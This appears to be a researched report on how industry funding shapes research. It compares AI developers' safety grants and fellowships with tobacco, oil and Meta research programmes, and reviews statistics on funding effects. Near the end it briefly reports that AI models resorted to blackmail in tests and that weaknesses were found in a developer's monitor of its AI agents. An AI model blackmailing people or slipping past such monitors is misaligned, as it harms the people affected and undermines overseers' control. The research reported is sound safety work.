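Comparing the number of papers on the subject before and after OpenAI's call for proposals would not measure the effect of the grants. The number would almost certainly increase a lot, since hardly anyone could have used OpenAI's experimental set-up before OpenAI published it. AI Singapore's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a repost of OpenAI's announcement, shows that OpenAI released its results and the code for running similar experiments together with the $10 million programme. A student who had never heard of the grants could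 have used the paper and code to start work right away.

Publication dates help a little in judging whether the grants led to a paper. OpenAI announced the grants on 14 December 2023, took applications until 18 February and promised decisions within four weeks. Papers that appeared before mid-March 2024 can't have resulted from a grant, although their authors may have hoped that early results would help them win one. Later papers are harder to interpret because OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May, and some researchers may have lost interest then for reasons unrelated to money.

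A better test would use the other topics in the same call. OpenAI also named interpretability and scalable oversight, but it didn't release a prominent paper and code for them on the same day. If work on all three subjects grew faster than work on similar subjects that OpenAI left out, the grants would be a plausible cause. If only work on weak-to-strong generalisation grew faster, the paper and code would be the better explanation. Other companies were promoting interpretability at the same time, which would complicate the comparison.

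The awards would also help, but the public record doesn't show how many went to this topic. The only award with a detailed public description, Oxford's, went to a different topic.

OpenAI's list had changed by April 2026, when it announced the Safety Fellowship. The priority areas included the oversight of AI agents but did not name weak-to-strong generalisation. A student who chose that topic for her thesis in 2024 because OpenAI was funding it could have finished after OpenAI had stopped naming it as a priority. Frequent changes like this would make it harder for any one developer to steer a field for long, but they would also encourage researchers to follow the latest list.

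The call may have influenced more people than OpenAI funded. If only a tenth of the roughly 2,650 rejected applicants went ahead with the project they had planned, that would be about 265 projects, more than five times the number OpenAI funded. Comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed measures the effect of getting the money, but if the losers also changed topic in order to apply, the comparison would miss that part of the call's influence.

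### Important questions or convenient ones

In the favourable view, calls for proposals let developers direct scarce research effort to problems they know are important. Their staff see how models fail before anyone outside does, and a professor who guesses from published papers may spend two years on a fault that developers have already fixed. Calls can also draw researchers to neglected topics. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps where they had no active grants. The Alignment Project's organisers similarly chose areas they thought AI safety researchers "currently underrate".

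Targeted funding doesn't necessarily produce worse science. Myers found that the NIH's targeted research may attract scientists productive enough to more than offset its extra cost.

On the unfavourable reading, developers narrow the field to questions they find comfortable, favouring tests and monitoring tools that help a company release its next model with more confidence over research on whether it should release the model at all. This preference can be innocent, since staff who write a list of topics will naturally think of problems they would like solved.

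The wording of a topic can also favour a particular answer. Thinking Machines Lab wants researchers to estimate "marginal risk", meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. This is a sensible measure for one release, but if several companies each release a slightly more dangerous model, each increase can look small while the total risk grows. In the same call, the company also asks for worst-case estimates of what an attacker could do with a model and welcomes proof that lasting safeguards are impossible, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted reassurance.

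The public evidence fits a mixture of the two readings. Evaluation and oversight are important by most accounts, even those of people who distrust developers, and they are also useful to the companies. The lists alone can't show for which reason developers included these topics.

Rejected proposals would be the most useful missing data. If, say, 200 of the 2,700 Fast Grants proposals were about the conduct of AI companies and OpenAI funded none of them, then the reviewers or the rules of the call kept the subject out. If nobody proposed the subject, researchers may have censored themselves or taken such ideas to another funder. To tell these two explanations apart, someone would have to ask applicants what they would have studied without the call, preferably before they learned whether they had won a grant.

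UK AISI could run a more precise test with documents it already holds from the Alignment Project. Independent readers could compare the first outline and the finished proposal for all 101 shortlisted projects, without knowing which came first, and record whether the research question changed or only the method. They could also check whether the donors and the panel favoured different projects in their scoring.

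How a developer treats the research it funds would help show whether it chose the topics for their importance. If its own teams use the results and it assigns its best people to the same problems, it probably believes the topics matter. If it publicises the grants but nobody there reads the papers, convenience is the better explanation. Outside researchers who take no developer money could also rank the topics by importance without knowing which ones appeared in a call. Close agreement with the developers' lists would weaken the charge that companies are narrowing the field to suit themselves.

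## Case histories from tobacco, oil and social media companies

A published list of research topics doesn't show why a company chose them. In older industries, lawsuits, leaks and freedom of information requests have opened company files, some of which record the reasons for such choices. Case histories built on these records can show that a means of influence exists and how it worked, but not how common it is, because historians mostly study companies that ended up in court or in the newspapers. AI developers' files are still largely closed, so a resemblance between one of their programmes and an older one is a reason to look for the same influence, but not proof of it.

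### Tobacco: sound answers to other questions

By the end of 1953, studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer had alarmed American smokers. On 4 January 1954, the cigarette makers responded by publishing an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not harmful, promised to help pay for research on smoking and health, and announced a research committee with independent scientific advisers.

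John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded the tobacco companies' chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The new Tobacco Industry Research Committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, the historian Brandt (2012) argues that the industry's campaign to create a scientific controversy depended on giving academics a conflict of interest. The method was not entirely new, since the committee's associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, had held the top scientific job at the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

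A scientific advisory board reviewed the council's ordinary grants, many of which went to respected researchers for basic work on genetics, viruses and the biology of cancer. The geneticist Clarence Cook Little already thought heredity was central to cancer when the companies made him the council's first scientific director, so they did not need to change his mind.

The other money went to "special projects", which bypassed the advisory board. In proposed findings for its lawsuit against the industry, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) argued that company lawyers recommended and administered these projects and that six manufacturers approved the lawyers' choices. Judge Kessler (2006) broadly accepted this argument in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*. She classed the special projects as joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers, and discussed them alongside "witness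 development", the industry's preparation of experts who could testify for it. She also found that over about 50 years the companies had suppressed and terminated research to protect their public position on smoking.

The tobacco industry used a separate body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in the dispute over second-hand smoke. A scientist from the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds sat on its board, and in 1992 one of the company's chemists proposed that the center sponsor a national survey of how much smoke people breathe. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* reports that the survey was meant to help fight a federal rule that might have required smoke-free workplaces. The industry influenced the research by deciding what to measure, and for what purpose, before any academic was involved. Measuring exposure to smoke is ordinary science, and the readings could still have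 been accurate.

The center also funded research on asthma. Philip Morris had been citing studies that linked children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking, and the center followed the same strategy, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*. Damp and infections do make children wheeze. Tobacco companies also promoted research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial distraction", meaning real and even important research that misleads by drawing attention to other causes of a harm.

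Suppose scientists have published 100 sound studies of childhood asthma, 20 of them about cigarette smoke. If tobacco companies pay for 80 more on damp, infection and heredity, the share about smoke falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. Every study is accurate, but a reader who surveys the field will think smoke matters less than before. Peer review would not catch this, because reviewers check whether a paper answers its question correctly, not whether the researchers should have studied a different one.

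*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a legal settlement in 1998 dissolved both research bodies and that Kessler's ruling barred the American companies from rebuilding them. The industry still funds science in other ways. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* reports that several literature reviews paid for by the tobacco-funded foundation relied on industry-funded studies without mentioning who had funded them. People who read only such a review do not learn who funded the studies, even if the original papers disclosed it.

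#### How AI developers' programmes compare

The closest structural parallel is the AI Safety Fund, which an industry body has managed since its independent administrator closed in 2025. Its donors, like the tobacco companies, can influence a field by choosing which questions to fund, even if they let scientists reach their own conclusions. There is no public evidence that developers' lawyers choose safety grants, or that any developer has used a grant programme to recruit friendly witnesses. It took decades of litigation to expose those practices in the tobacco industry, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

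The tobacco council, however, mostly paid people to study causes of disease other than smoking, while AI developers' calls for proposals are about their own products. This difference follows from what the companies say in public. Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, so any study that confirmed the danger contradicted them, whereas several AI developers say that their products may be very dangerous.

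The simplest version of the tobacco comparison is wrong for a developer that already warns of catastrophe, because such a developer has little reason to pay for doubt about whether AI is risky in general. It still has reasons to avoid more specific findings, such as evidence that its next model is unsafe to release. Warning of danger can also help it commercially, by making its models sound powerful and the company sound responsible. If developers do steer research, they would therefore probably support work on the dangers of AI and leave out work on their own decisions. Their calls for proposals fit this pattern, though possibly for innocent reasons.

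### Oil: contracts with universities

Oil companies may be a better comparison for a company that concedes its product is harmful. Many have moved from denying climate change to accepting it and funding research on solutions. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 publications on the industry's links with universities in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Only 14 were academic, and the other 21 were reports by campaign groups, students or university staff, who had good reason to focus on the worst cases.

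Documents in the review show that advisers to industry saw universities as a source of credibility. A 1978 manual for industries facing regulation recommended giving grants to leading experts, but discreetly, because "the experts themselves must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity". In 2017 a public relations firm suggested to BP that Princeton University could help in "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon". The firm's proposal is not evidence that BP adopted it, let alone that anyone at Princeton changed a result.

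Some of oil companies' best-known research partnerships are with university energy centres. ExxonMobil and three other companies backed Stanford's Global Climate and Energy Project when it began in 2002, and oil companies have been among the main sponsors of the MIT Energy Initiative. Energy centres have practical reasons to work with oil companies, which own the wells and pipelines that researchers need to study and can test new methods on a large scale.

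The concern is what sponsors get in return. Five of the reports in the review examined how partnerships could threaten academic freedom. The contracts they were able to obtain included terms that:

- restricted what researchers could create or publish;
- allowed donors and corporate partners a majority on academic governing boards;
- gave sponsors the first rights to intellectual property.

Hiltner and colleagues summarise these terms across several universities without saying which centre each one applied to, so the terms are not evidence about Stanford or MIT. They also come only from contracts that became available, and those contracts may not be typical.

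The review gives more detail about the University of Calgary, where the pipeline company Enbridge endowed a centre for corporate sustainability. Enbridge could stop paying at any time if it was dissatisfied. It sought a say over the centre's staff, student awards and board members, and negotiated opportunities for its executives and clients to meet researchers. The university's president at the time sat on Enbridge's board and owned shares in the company. When staff objected, administrators defended the company's right to use its investment to "make amends and possibly receive some positive PR".

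That reply is reasonable but incomplete. Publicity for a donor does no harm if the research is independent, and AI developers also get publicity from their grants. The reply doesn't explain, however, why a donor interested only in its reputation would need a say over who works at the centre.

Sponsors have also been involved in individual studies. Emails released under a freedom of information request showed that the coal company TransAlta helped to assign, review and publicise a University of Alberta professor's research on the health effects of coal plants. The professor asked the company for comments on his drafts. He reported no harm to local residents, and TransAlta used the work, which had not been peer reviewed, to lobby against a phase-out of coal. Louisiana State University let oil donors review academic studies and influence research activities, according to a Guardian investigation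 described in DeSmog's *How Oil And Gas Companies Infiltrate Higher Education to Maintain Influence* (2024).

The MIT case is less clear-cut. The MIT Energy Initiative's report *The Future of Natural Gas* endorsed gas as "a bridge to a low carbon future", and a Senate committee heard testimony on it in 2011. Several of its authors had financial ties to the oil and gas industry. Many independent experts at the time also thought gas could replace coal while renewable energy became cheaper, so the authors may well have reached the same conclusion without the money. Even so, the ties made the university's endorsement less independent than it looked to policymakers.

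#### How AI developers' programmes compare

AI developers' published grant terms are milder than the harshest oil contracts. None gives a developer a seat on a university's governing board or first rights to a grantee's inventions. The resemblance to Enbridge is in softer arrangements, such as OpenAI's yearly reviews of some long grants. An adviser to the Alignment Project sits on OpenAI's board, but this is a smaller overlap than a university president sitting on a donor's board.

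The developers' fellowships are the closest parallel to TransAlta's involvement. Close supervision can improve the work, and the published fellowship papers name the mentors, whereas TransAlta's role became public only through the emails. Still, a study of a developer's safeguards should carry less weight when it comes from a fellow the developer supervises than when it comes from someone the developer has never paid.

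### Meta's study of the 2020 election

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, invited outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. This is the most useful of the three histories for AI, because the company controlled the product, the data and the researchers' access to both. The research was also the best protected of the three from company influence, since the academics had thought hard about their independence.

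Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team. The founders of Social Science One, a partnership between academics and industry, had recommended them, and the two insisted from the start that Meta could not interfere with publication, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They hired their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's.

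Meta's 2020 US election research partnership also had an observer, University of Wisconsin professor Michael Wagner, who watched more than 500 hours of meetings, read emails and drafts, and interviewed 41 people. His account to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, shows fairly precisely who controlled what.

| Decision | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Study design | The academics, but Meta could refuse on privacy or legal grounds and would not build new features to test |
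| Analysis and wording of the papers | The academics |
| Raw data on individual users | Meta |
| Which academics took part | The two leads, from people already connected with Social Science One |
| Order in which the papers appeared | Both sides, with guidance from Meta |
| How Facebook's feed worked during the study | Meta |

Wagner thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think the project was a model for others. He wrote in *Science* that the academics had "independence by permission". They could do a great deal, but only within limits that Meta set.

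The limits were sometimes hard to see, and outsiders could not ask for specific data without knowing that the company held it. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and was refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible, and that another team was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

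The order of publication also suited Meta. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on the platform first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. These experiments were the quickest to analyse, so the academics had a good reason to agree. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, and many news outlets ran headlines saying that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms' key features alone did not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner, some of the academics and *Science* thought Meta had overstated the findings. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Meta also asked *Science* to add a question mark to its headline, "Wired to Split", and the journal declined.

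Not every result helped Meta. One of the four papers concluded that Facebook's feed increased the separation of liberals and conservatives. The academics published it anyway, so the rules on publication evidently worked. Critics disputed the finding in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023).

#### The feed that changed

One of the experiments compared Facebook's usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses what users see, with one that showed the newest posts first. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed. This made the algorithm appear to protect users from misinformation.

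A year later, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Meta made some of them during the experiment, but the paper by Guess and colleagues did not report the changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent from election day until the following March.

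For every 100 untrustworthy items in the newest-first feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. The emergency period covered the last seven weeks of a 13-week experiment. Without a 24 percent drop in those weeks, the algorithmic feed would have had about 68 items, so the algorithm would still have reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but by 32 percent instead of 41. This rough calculation is only illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and election rumours may have surged in the same weeks.

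Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta responded to the criticism by saying it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and the academics said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. If Meta did tell them, the academics share responsibility for the omission. An editor at *Science* said that no correction was warranted but that he cared about how people cited the paper before the next election (both replies are in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*). A correction to the article appeared that December (Guess, 2024), though the timing alone doesn't show that it concerned the emergency changes.

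Meta very probably changed the feed because it feared unrest, not to improve the study. The episode is still a warning, because the academics' protections, such as registering their plans in advance, did not cover Meta's changes to the product. Outsiders also cannot fully check the criticism, because it too relies on data from Meta. An earlier error in data that Meta supplied through Social Science One was discovered only after researchers had published several papers.

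#### How AI developers' programmes compare

Researchers who test an AI model through a developer's servers face the same problem, because the developer can change the model or its filters during a study and the researchers may not notice. Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction could have distorted results in this way. Researchers who use open-weight models avoid the problem because they keep their own copy.

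The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI also resemble Meta's project. Assessors learn things that no outsider could, but the developer decides which records and staff they see. METR has more access at Anthropic than the academics had at Meta. OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are more likely to allow the problem Wagner described, in which employees answer the question but don't mention what the assessor should have asked.

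The AI programmes lack an observer like Wagner. Assessors can report their own difficulties, but they have a relationship with the developer to protect. A critic who had already been paid in full and needed no further access could describe the process more freely. Embedded assessments are small enough that one observer could probably follow several at once.

Developers can also narrow what researchers study by giving them only some of the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that in a later project on teenagers' wellbeing, Meta barred four selected laboratories from asking what content the teenagers had seen. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for others. The outside laboratories could not have discovered this. Similarly, an AI developer that shared the length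 and timing of teenagers' chatbot conversations but withheld the text, even if only to protect privacy, would prevent researchers from finding out what the chatbot had told a teenager in distress.

Researchers can sometimes study a platform without the company's permission. In 2024 an American team used a browser extension to change what 1,256 volunteers saw on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days. The amount of hostile political content they saw affected their feelings towards the other party, contrary to the Meta-funded studies, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The funding may not explain the difference, because the team studied another platform in another election and altered a specific kind of content. But X could not choose the researchers, limit the design or decide which result came out first.

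For studies that depend on a developer, a simple contract term would fix the problem that Bagchi and colleagues found. The developer could promise either to keep the tested version of the model available until the study ends or to give the researchers a dated list of every change to the model, which they would be free to publish.

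## Statistical comparisons of industry-funded and independent research

Researchers measure how often company money and favourable conclusions go together by collecting many studies of one subject, sorting them by funder and counting the conclusions. Case histories cannot show this frequency. If company-funded studies favour the funder more often than independent studies do, the difference is called a funding effect, whether or not the money caused it.

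### How to measure a funding effect

Imagine 200 studies of a company's product, half of them paid for by the company.

| Funder | Favourable conclusion | Unfavourable conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Independent sources | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The risk ratio compares the shares of favourable studies:

*risk ratio = (80 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 100) = 1.33*

A company-funded study is therefore a third more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The odds ratio compares the number of favourable studies for each unfavourable one:

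*odds ratio = (80 ÷ 20) ÷ (60 ÷ 40) = 2.67*

An odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when the conclusion is rare in both groups. The odds ratio of 2.67 therefore doesn't mean that the company's studies were 2.67 times as likely to be favourable, which would be impossible, since 2.67 times 60 percent is 160 percent.

Odds ratios and risk ratios can differ just as widely in real data. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. These counts give an odds ratio of 2.9 but a risk ratio of only 1.15.

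### Reviews of passive smoking

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, found an unusually large funding effect. They collected 106 review articles, published between 1980 and 1995, on whether passive smoking harms health. Two assessors rated the articles' quality and recorded their conclusions without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the articles. Barnes and Bero classed authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

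Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of reaching that conclusion were 88.4 times as high for affiliated authors as for others. The 95 percent confidence interval for this odds ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 16.4 to 476.5. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion, so a reader could not have relied on an article's quality as a warning.

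The British Medical Journal news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that industry-affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to find passive smoking harmless. That ratio is impossible given the counts. At least 13 percent of reviews by unaffiliated authors (10 of at most 77) reached the same conclusion. Even if every affiliated author had reached it, they would have been less than eight times as likely to do so, which is still a very large difference.

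The study cannot separate influence from selection, because tobacco companies had reason to invite authors who already doubted the danger. Its sample also included papers from symposia, some of which the industry may have organised for such authors. However, if some authors counted as unaffiliated had secretly taken tobacco money, the true difference was probably larger than estimated.

### Drug and device trials

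Funding effects are easier to measure in medicine than in most fields, because most trial reports name their funders and many trials are similar enough to compare. Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), examined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

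| Sponsored compared with other studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on benefits | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

The risk ratio for overall conclusions is almost the same as in the invented table. At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies reach favourable conclusions, about 80 of every 100 sponsored studies do. The evidence on harms is too weak to use because its confidence interval includes 1, the value for no difference.

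On standard measures of bias, sponsored studies did not differ from other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks miss.

Part of the difference could be legitimate, because a company is more likely to pay for a large trial after seeing promising early results, and a good drug should do well in a fair test. The reviewers rated the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality and the evidence on benefits as moderate quality.

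Some smaller studies find no significant funding effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre, reports no significant link between funding and conclusions. In that review, 32 of 40 industry-funded trials and 7 of 11 independent ones had positive conclusions, a risk ratio of 1.26. This ratio is close to the Cochrane estimate, and 11 independent trials are far too few to distinguish a difference of this size from chance.

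The effect may be larger in nutrition research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times more likely to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. The wording suggests that this is also an odds ratio.

### What could produce the difference

Bias can enter at almost any stage of a study. The possible routes listed by the Cochrane researchers included the framing of the question, the design, the analysis and "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). The table separates five explanations and gives a possible AI version of each.

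| Explanation | In drug research | In AI safety research | A way to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | A company tests whether its drug lowers cholesterol, not whether it prevents heart attacks | A developer funds tests of its models but not studies of its release decisions | Compare the topics of funded and independent work |
| Choice of comparator | The drug is up against a placebo or a weak dose of a rival | A new safeguard is up against a model with no safeguards | Compare the alternatives that each group tests |
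| Unpublished results | The company keeps failed trials to itself | Researchers drop a test that embarrasses the developer | Match lists of funded projects with published papers |
| Interpretation | The summary is more positive than the data | The abstract calls a fault rare when the tests were too few to tell | Ask readers to draw conclusions from the results alone |
| Selection of researchers | The company hires doctors who already favour the drug | The developer funds people who share its outlook | Follow the same researchers before and after their first grant |

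Selective publication could produce the whole effect even if every published study were honest. Suppose 60 of 100 company-funded trials have favourable results, the same rate as in the independent group, but the company withholds 25 of the 40 unfavourable trials. Then 60 of the 75 published trials, or 80 percent, are favourable. The Cochrane finding on the reporting of outcomes does not rule this out, because it concerns outcomes missing from published trials, not trials that were never published.

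The Cochrane review contains direct evidence for one of the five explanations, interpretation: conclusions agreed with results about 17% less often in sponsored trials than in independent ones. It is unclear how much each of the other explanations contributes, partly because papers say so little about what sponsors did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared statins, a type of cholesterol drug, with other drugs. Industry funded 95 of them, but only 20 of those disclosed the sponsor's role, and just one of the 20 stated that the sponsor had no part in the design or analysis.

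### Energy centres and natural gas

Outside medicine, researchers often have to compare opinions rather than trial results. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, studied reports from 26 university centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They used VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative text is, to score 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned energy sources.

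Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable sources such as wind and hydro power. They wrote as positively about gas as the gas industry's associations did. Centres less dependent on this funding were more positive about solar and hydro power than about gas. Funders were often hard to identify, and only 23 percent of the reports that MIT, Columbia and Stanford's centres published between 2009 and 2020 acknowledged any funding.

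*Comments on Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) argues that the evidence does not support Almond and colleagues' main conclusion. Bordoff and Heal both work at Columbia, and Bordoff is affiliated with its energy centre, one of the centres that Almond and colleagues classed as fossil-funded. Their technical objections are nonetheless serious. VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so it rates "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" as very positive. About a third of the Columbia extracts they checked were not sentences, and the extract with the second-highest score was mostly a list of references.

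Bordoff and Heal also used ChatGPT to rate the attitude to gas in 1,556 extracts from the Columbia centre. It rated 24 percent as positive, compared with VADER's 68 percent. This is good evidence that VADER overstated the centre's enthusiasm, but not that the difference between centres is false. VADER may have overstated every centre's enthusiasm by the same amount, and Bordoff and Heal would need to repeat the ChatGPT test on the other centres to check.

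Bordoff and Heal's objection about topics is harder to answer. The Columbia centre writes about wars, trade and energy security, while many of the comparison centres focus on climate change. A report on how gas supplies strengthen an alliance will sound more positive than one on methane leaks, whoever funds it. Bordoff and Heal add that the centres with less fossil-fuel funding were more favourable to oil, which is the opposite of what the funding explanation predicts, and that Almond and colleagues did not highlight this result.

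Almond and colleagues also found that fossil-funded centres wrote more positively when they named their own funders. This is harder to explain by differences in what the centres study, although a sentence thanking a donor would score as positive even if the research were impartial. The study's evidence is suggestive but much weaker than the medical evidence. Almond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence, as Bordoff and Heal (2025) note in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*.

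### Industry ties in computing and social media research

Most comparable work on technology companies counts financial ties without comparing conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77, or 52 percent, had received money directly from large technology companies at some point in their careers. (The list of companies included OpenAI.)

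Of the 33 professors who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding was known, 19, or 58 percent, had received industry funding. The share was also 58 percent for AI professors in general, so these data give no sign that companies favoured ethics researchers over their colleagues. Funding was unknown for another 16 ethics researchers, so the true share for ethics researchers could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent.

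Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can influence researchers without any intention to manipulate them, because people who depend on a company gradually absorb its view of a problem. Their count of financial associations cannot test this, since their broader measure, which covers 97 percent of ethics researchers with known financial histories, would include a professor who won a Google fellowship as a student and has criticised Google ever since. They collected the data before most developers had started their current safety programmes.

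*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked whether researchers disclosed industry ties in 295 social media papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The study looked for authors who had worked for, received money from or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period for which each journal requires disclosure.

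They found such ties for 49 percent of the papers, but a reader could identify them from the paper itself in only 20 percent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and some authors may have thought that writing a paper with a Google employee three years earlier did not count. None of the editors with ties disclosed them in the published papers.

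Even these figures are probably too low. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that public records had shown only 14 percent of the years in which a company funded an editor.

Hidden ties make a funding effect look smaller than it is. Suppose 60 of the 100 company-funded studies in the invented table at the start do not disclose their funding, roughly the proportion of ties that readers of the social media papers could not see. A researcher would class those 60 as independent, so the independent group would appear to have 108 favourable studies out of 160, or 67.5 percent, and the risk ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.19.

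Industry ties were also unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users rather than product design, much as tobacco companies preferred research on other causes of disease. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers whose interests already suited them. They did not compare the conclusions of industry-tied and independent research on the same topic.

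Studies of AI research have similar gaps. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and cite fewer papers without such funding. This could spread a company's framing of a problem, but citations do not show what the papers concluded. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a prominent article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had undisclosed commercial affiliations. A single article does not show how common such non-disclosure is.

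### How far the results apply to AI safety

Drug companies usually want trials to show that their products work, whereas much AI safety research looks for faults. Researchers supported by AI developers often find faults in those developers' own products. For example, Anthropic's fellows included Claude in the tests that found models resorting to blackmail, and other fellows discovered subliminal learning. A METR employee who received access but no money from Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents.

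These examples show that support from a developer does not prevent unwelcome findings, but they do not rule out an effect. Blackmail and subliminal learning are problems for the whole industry, so reporting them gave Anthropic's rivals no advantage. A developer can also benefit from learning about a weakness in time to fix it.

There is also no way to know how many faults went unreported. If funded researchers published six serious faults in a model where independent researchers would have published ten, the funded papers would still look critical. For AI safety, a better test of a "favourable" conclusion is whether it helps the developer with a decision. A paper can report alarming behaviour and still be favourable if it concludes that the developer's safeguards are good enough for release.

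The medical results apply best to evaluations that a developer pays for before releasing a model. These evaluations resemble drug trials because the company wants to sell the product and has some control over the test. The medical results apply less well to a gift for research in mathematical theory. The Cochrane review also covered trials that companies ran themselves, so its estimate may be too high for research in which the funder has no role after paying. In the data from Siena and colleagues, results favoured the sponsor in 91 percent of trials with an industry author and 79 percent of those without one. This difference is a reason to treat closely supervised fellowships with more caution than gifts, although the data included no independently funded group for comparison.

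Outsiders can often repeat a test of a public AI model within days, whereas repeating a drug trial may take years. Easy replication should discourage funded AI researchers from overstating their results, but it doesn't help when the model is unreleased or when nobody has studied a question that could embarrass the funder.

### How to compare AI safety papers

A limited search found no study comparing the conclusions of developer-funded and independent AI safety papers, though one may exist. Researchers could conduct one by collecting papers that test public models for the same fault, such as deception, and identifying each paper's support from acknowledgements, lists of fellows and tax returns. They should record cash, API credits and special access separately, since a paper may have any combination of these.

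Assessors would then read the papers with the names of authors, funders and models removed. They would record how serious a fault the tests revealed, which alternatives the researchers compared, and whether the abstract matched the results. This would separate the interpretation of the results from the choice of comparator.

Comparing all funded papers with all independent ones would be misleading if one group simply worried more about AI. A better measure would use each group's treatment of rival models:

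*leniency = (fault rate in rivals' models − fault rate in the funder's models) in funded papers − the same difference in independent papers*

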